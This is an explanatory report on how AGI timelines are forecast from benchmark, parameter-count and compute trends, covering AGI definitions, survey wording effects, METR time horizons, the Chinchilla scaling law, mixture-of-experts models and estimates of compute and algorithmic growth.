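# Forecasting timelines to artificial general intelligence from benchmark and compute trends

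## What is being forecast, and how does a trend become a date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable person can do. Nobody can measure the distance to it directly, so many forecasters extend trends they can measure, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the systems' test scores. As of late 2026, the resulting dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert put AGI at 2050.

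That gap arises partly because the two groups disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are forecasting different events under different conditions. The second cause is easier to clear up.

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line that predicts a flat's rent from its floor area has two parameters, a slope and a starting value, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. The model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens.

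Training sets the parameters. Its first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a passage ("The capital of France is ...") and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that coding suits this method because a computer can check whether a program works. But the feedback is sparse, since the model may get back a single "right" or "wrong" after hundreds of pages of reasoning. 80,000 Hours (2026), the careers-advice organisation whose podcast Wiblin hosts, gives this as a reason the method uses so much computing power.

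Forecasters measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total used to train a model. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Inference compute is what a trained model uses each time it runs. A model that works on a problem for a minute before answering uses much more of it than one that answers immediately.

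A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of hard mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

### Which AGI?

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had helped write a definition of AGI, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

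That definition comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), who describe AGI in *A Definition of AGI* as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make the definition testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10 points, and adapted tests designed for people to measure them. An AI that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

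| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
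| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Those totals rose 30 points in about two and a half years, and at the same pace they would gain the remaining 43 by early 2029. But if each row is extended separately, the total stalls at 77 and AGI never arrives, because the scores for long-term storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but the example shows that in any composite score, fast progress on some components can hide a lack of progress on others.

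The standstill on storage worried Hendrycks and colleagues most. The test items are mundane, such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. Developers work around the gap by feeding long records into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The scoring counts this as working memory, and they argue that it breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. In their view, an AI with 90 points and a zero for storage would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

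A deeper doubt is whether human tests are informative when given to machines. Asking a person to retell a story the next day is a useful memory test because people who can do it can usually remember other things too. That correlation may not hold in a neural network. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, treats whether it does as an open question that validating the tests on humans cannot settle.

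Other definitions set the bar by comparison with workers. Google DeepMind researchers distinguish levels of AGI. As Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises them, "competent" AGI beats the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI beats the 90th. The Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict in one way, because it includes robotics, which lags, and too loose in another, because an AI could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs.

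Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has more or less given up on the word. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates, the forecasters date narrower milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
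- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher well before anyone sells a cheap system that beats good lawyers and accountants at their own jobs, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2050 for the second need not conflict. But differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasters. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI only a 25% chance by 2039. TED-AI has no price limit, but it requires at least as much ability as the institute's AGI.

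*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that helps show how much wording alone can affect a forecast. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

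| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The median dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, and the gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than sixty years. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Working through concrete cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents may also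 have pictured physical work, or actual adoption, when they read "occupation".

A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Researchers asked for the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is an incomplete report of this survey, since the same population also gave 2116 when asked about almost the same thing.

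### Medians, most likely years and 10% chances

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves. A 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 are two points on that averaged curve, and either could be used in a headline.

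Most AGI timeline forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty, because if progress stalls, it could stall for a long time. In a forecast skewed this way, the most likely year (the mode) falls before the median, sometimes by several years.

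Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That was their most likely year at the time, but their medians were later. Around the turn of the year, several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, mistakenly compared that most likely year with a new model's output for median assumptions and reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians directly and reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

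Company forecasts can be even vaguer. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's phrases, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while the probability it has in mind is unclear. If a forecast has no clear probability, a missed date is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

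Conditions matter too. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. Multiply the two and the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, with even odds arriving later in the 2050s. (Combining group medians this way is rough, but the direction is right.)

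### From a trend to a date

Trend forecasts differ in their data and mathematics, but they all rest on the same three premises:

1. **Growth:** a measured quantity will keep growing at some stated rate.
2. **Mapping:** that quantity tracks the ability the forecaster cares about.
3. **Threshold:** AGI, or whatever the milestone is, lies at a known point on the scale.

If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the sum is short:

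waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The research organisation METR popularised a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes half the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the best model in January 2027 has a horizon of 16 hours, that horizons double every four months, and that AGI corresponds to a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting from 16 to 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 months, so AGI would arrive in May 2029.

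The table changes one premise at a time.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 7 | 28 | May 2029 |
| Growth: horizon doubles every 7 months | 7 | 49 | February 2031 |
| Growth: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7 | 21 | October 2028 |
| Growth: each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 7 | 38 | March 2030 |
| Mapping: horizon on real work is 1 hour, not 16 | 11 | 44 | September 2030 |
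| Mapping: as above, and it doubles only every 8 months | 11 | 88 | May 2034 |
| Threshold: one working month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 13 | February 2028 |
| Threshold: a forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 | February 2031 |

A trend that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months reaches the career-length threshold in July 2036. Every row starts from the same benchmark result.

Raising the threshold fortyfold, from a year to a career, adds only 21 months to the forecast. The wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even large errors in it change the date relatively little. A slower doubling time, by contrast, lengthens the whole wait proportionally. If each doubling takes just 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take no more than 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by May 2030.

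The AI Futures Project prefers an accelerating curve of this kind. Its forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point shoot upwards. Their forecast therefore depends on a parameter that nobody can estimate precisely. Replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, made the forecast date for the Automated Coder five years later, 2034. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing the parameter that controls the acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

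Kwa's own model uses effective compute instead of time horizons. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An S-shaped curve then converts it into the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and most of the uncertainty comes from this conversion. Across the range of steepness Kwa allows for the curve, going from half the tasks to 99% takes anywhere from about a thousand times to more than 200 million times as much effective compute. The median date for 99% is mid-2032, but Kwa puts little weight on the exact year.

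People can also agree about a benchmark's future and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil regards benchmarks as a weaker guide to progress towards AGI than Lifland does. Wiblin gives a reason to be cautious about METR's chart. The people whose times set the scale were new to each piece of software, and an employee who already knew it might need a tenth of the time on some tasks. Dividing every horizon by ten would delay the date in the invented forecast by 13 months.

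In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would take a horizon of a hundred years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, so at a four-month doubling time the trend would reach it a little over three years later. Kokotajlo was then using a horizon of three years as the threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo lowered it to one year, a judgement based on how good Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed. It also records a cut in the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based on new measurements. Together with some smaller changes, these moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

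By August the group had added another scale, coding uplift, which measures how much more programmers get done with AI than without it. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder is "much less uncertain" on this scale because the milestone concerns how useful AI is to a software team. The scale's weakness is a lack of historical data. Kokotajlo had already called uplift a much better trend to extrapolate, "if only we had the data".

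## Does a model with more parameters have more ability?

Parameter counts are the simplest trend to extend, since each model has a single count. They became the public measure of progress with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was far more capable. Other developers followed with Jurassic-1 (178 billion), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), and many people assumed GPT-4 would be even bigger.

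Before GPT-4 was released, a rumour spread that it would have 100 trillion parameters. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, had given that figure to *Wired* in 2021, citing conversations with OpenAI. The number was especially appealing because it is close to common estimates of how many synapses a human brain has. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the newsletter's author took responsibility for making the claim go viral, and counted five million views for two images comparing GPT-3 with the supposed GPT-4. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the claim "complete bullshit". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size. Semafor reported that it had about one trillion parameters, a hundredth of the rumoured number.

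The rumour was partly right, because larger models do predict text better if developers use the same method and have enough data. The difficulty is having enough data, and a formula from a year before GPT-4 makes it possible to calculate how much a shortage matters.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data:

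L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. The remaining letters are constants, which the group estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

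E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence like "My favourite colour is ..." will end. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

Training compute C, in FLOP, ties the two penalties together:

C ≈ 6ND

During training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore double the size of a model only by halving the number of training tokens.

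DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues worked, had trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens. To test their law, they spent roughly the same compute on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. The table puts both through the formula, along with two models from other developers. (The constants come from DeepMind's own training text, so those two rows are only rough.)

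| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

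A loss of 1.94 means that Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of about 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. The difference is small, but Chinchilla beat all three larger models across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher according to the formula C ≈ 6ND, but training Gopher with that much compute would only have lowered its predicted loss to 1.98.

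The data penalty also shows what was wrong with the rumour, because adding parameters does not reduce it. A model with infinitely many parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. A 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 trained on the same number of tokens would have used about 300 times Chinchilla's compute and still had a slightly higher predicted loss.

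Developers had neglected data partly because of earlier research. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They trace part of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the parameters is. It should shrink over a training run and be small by the end. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they measured early in a run came while the adjustments were still large, and short training looked worse than it was. This made small compute budgets seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly as compute increased.

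The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in 2024 from data they extracted from one of the paper's charts. With their values, Chinchilla still beats Gopher, but by about half the margin. Estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget also vary, from 40 billion parameters by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to 70 billion in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which refitted the formula for a different collection of text. By the original formula, the loss differs by less than 0.01 between those two sizes, so two models could be about equally good even if one had almost twice as many parameters.

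Extrapolation is a bigger worry for forecasters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger training runs than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict ability, because models with equal pretraining loss can differ in what they can do.

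### Gaining ability without adding parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues' law describes models that have only been pretrained and that use all their parameters on every token. Many leading models now receive further training after pretraining and use only some of their parameters on each token.

Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 (those whose parameters anyone can download) are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. About 104 billion parameters, or 3.7%, are active per token, including the parts that every token passes through, according to Raschka's table in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. So K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does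 roughly 40% less arithmetic per token. A model's active parameter count can't be calculated from its total alone, because the active share ranges from 2.9% to 20.8% across the 75 models that Raschka lists.

Parameters that are inactive for a given token still improve a model's performance. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates from published experiments that a model using an eighth of its parameters per token does as well as a conventional one trained with three times the compute. With a thirtieth active, the gain is about sixfold. But he adds in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that such models need more data per active parameter, so the gain may shrink when text runs short.

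Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six distilled models. The distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, according to D-Central's catalogue of open models. They gained some of R1's reasoning skill without repeating the training that produced it, so neither their size nor their own training compute accounts for what went into training R1.

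Developers can also save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the memory the parameters take up by three quarters without changing the parameter count, which leaves room for a bigger model or more users on the same chips. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but a model can learn to tolerate the rounding if developers simulate it during training. Moonshot did this for an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and InfoQ (2025) reports that it generated text about twice as fast as a result.

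Developers also train small models on many more tokens than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train on one. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it.

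Microsoft's Phi-3 medium, for example, has 14 billion parameters, and Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists 4.8 trillion training tokens for it, or about 340 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives it a loss of 1.95. That is lower than Gopher's, with a twentieth of the parameters, and almost as low as Chinchilla's, at a fifth of the running cost. The comparison is loose because Microsoft filtered its training text heavily, but it shows why a company with many users would rather overtrain a small model.

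Reinforcement learning can raise ability without a change in size. In October 2026, 99 days after K3, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters and no new pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company used substantially more compute on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports a larger gain, from about 44 to 55, on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

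The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from that of inference compute, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

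Some of OpenAI's best-known advances may have involved no increase in model size. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from the same pretrained network, based partly on how their knowledge varies with the date of events. If he is right, the parameter count of OpenAI's main models did not change from May 2024 to November 2025, while they went from answering immediately to reasoning through hard problems.

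OpenAI did release a much larger model during that time, GPT-4.5, but many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him calling this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

### How large are the leading models now?

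According to The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their current flagship models, so the trend in parameter counts since 2023 combines exact figures for open-weight models with guesses about the strongest models.

At first, frontier language models got smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* pointed out that the best open-weight models of the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, outperformed the original GPT-4 with only 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Models have since started growing again. The largest Kimi model had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion a year later.

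This is hard to square with an analysis by the market research firm Omdia, which Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported in April. Omdia found that frontier parameter counts had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5% a year since then. Part of the explanation is that an average since 2021 blends the fall with the recovery, and K3 came out only after the analysis. The starting point matters just as much:

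| Comparison | Change per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to Kimi K3 (2026), total parameters | +59% |
| Switch Transformer (2021) to Kimi K3, total parameters | about +10% |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3, active parameters | −8% |

Hoffmann and colleagues list the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, at 1.7 trillion parameters. A forecaster could use any of these rows as the trend in model size. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

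Outsiders estimate the sizes of the closed models from indirect evidence. Nesov infers from their similar prices that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are probably in the same size class, though a price also includes an unknown profit margin. Other researchers estimate size by testing models on obscure facts, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store them, but critics dispute the estimates.

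Nesov's main method starts from the hardware. To produce text, chips have to read through the model's parameters again and again, so the parameters must sit in fast memory. A model can be spread over several racks of chips, but each token then has to pass through the racks in turn, and users will only wait so long. Nesov reckons that two racks of Nvidia's GB200 system are about the limit. Each holds roughly 14 terabytes. If half of that goes to parameters and each takes 4 bits (half a byte), the largest practical model has

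2 × 7 trillion bytes ÷ 0.5 bytes per parameter = 28 trillion parameters

For the H100 chips of 2023, the same method gives only 1.3 trillion parameters. That would help explain why model sizes stopped growing after GPT-4 and then rose sharply as newer systems arrived.

Nesov estimates that the largest feasible model size is about 2 trillion total parameters in 2025, 10 to 20 trillion in 2026 and 200 trillion or more in 2028. The next tenfold increase would take until about 2032. Limited training compute can keep a model well below these ceilings. Some of the later growth would happen because developers run out of new text and have to put more of their compute into model size. Nesov expects this to make the models of 2031 four times larger than they would be with unlimited data. None of the companies has confirmed any of these figures.

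### What a parameter count still tells a forecaster

A parameter count is still useful for working out what hardware a model needs. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at the 4 bits that Moonshot uses. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips. K3 is free to download, but very few people could run it at home.

The active parameter count is a better guide to running cost. According to Nesov, the cost of reading input rises with the active parameters and hardly depends on the total, while the cost of writing output depends heavily on how much text the model has in its context. Running cost matters for any definition of AGI that includes a price limit, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's cap of five times the cost of human labour, because a model could be able to do a job years before it is cheap enough to meet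 the definition.

A model's total parameter count also partly indicates how much it can store. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and tool use. But Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, scores far higher on a test of factual recall, and GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, has a similar lead on research-level physics problems. These models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of parameters. Still, it fits the idea that a small model can learn to write good code more easily than it can memorise a large number of facts.

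## How fast is computing power for AI growing, and can it continue?

Training compute is a better quantity to extrapolate than parameter count, because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training. It has also grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
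| Compute used to train a frontier language model (since 2020) | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training one | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI previously estimated that computing power for AI models of all kinds had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. That rate falls within the 90% interval for the newer training figure, which is 4 to 6 times a year, so there is no clear sign that growth has sped up.

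The trend is less certain for the last two years, because the leading companies rarely publish how much compute their training runs use. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in July 2025. If the trend has held, the largest run of December 2026 is about ten times bigger, but outsiders can't check this. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute (*The least understood driver of AI progress*).

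Total computing capacity is easier to track. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which covers research and serving users as well as training.

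### Where the growth comes from

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, better chips or a longer run. Since 2020, the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for spending on more chips at once. Multiplying by the gain in performance per dollar gives roughly the measured total:

2.5 (more spending at once) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (better value) ≈ 5.2

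On a logarithmic scale, spending on more chips accounts for over half of the growth in training compute, and longer training runs account for about a fifth. Epoch AI estimates a larger share for longer runs, about a third of the growth since 2018.

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to stop contributing. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts a very long run may do worse than one who waits for better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the economic limit on run length is about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If the other sources of growth continue, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

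Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data end in 2025, soon after that jump, so the 49% average may overstate the trend. The average also uses purchase prices, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

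These figures may understate progress in running models, though. Agents need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes all three, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

### Getting more from the same compute

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, although better data contributes to it too. The simplest way to estimate it takes three steps:

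1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score of 60% on some benchmark.
2. Find the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Plot their compute against their release dates and measure how fast it falls.

Suppose a model from January 2024 needed 10^25 FLOP to score 60%, and one from January 2026 needed 10^24. The compute required would have fallen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

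With so few models at each level, the results can be absurd. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 240 million-fold in a year.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues took a more statistical approach, fitting a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and letting parameters and data become more effective at a constant rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people often round to 3. Such methods assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Ho now concedes that this assumption is clearly false and could have made an estimated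 growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Most later estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. It measures how quickly other developers can match a given level of capability after someone first reaches it. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and that such models are easy to match with less compute. Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

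Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms make each FLOP three times as productive, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year. A ten-thousandfold gain, about as much as raw training compute has grown since 2020, then takes

log(10,000) ÷ log(13.5) ≈ 3.5 years

Now suppose compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat. Effective compute then grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and the same gain takes 6.1 years. The delay is fairly mild because the calculation assumes that algorithms still improve threefold a year, which recent research gives reasons to doubt.

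### Do algorithms improve without more compute?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the specific inventions behind the gains. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

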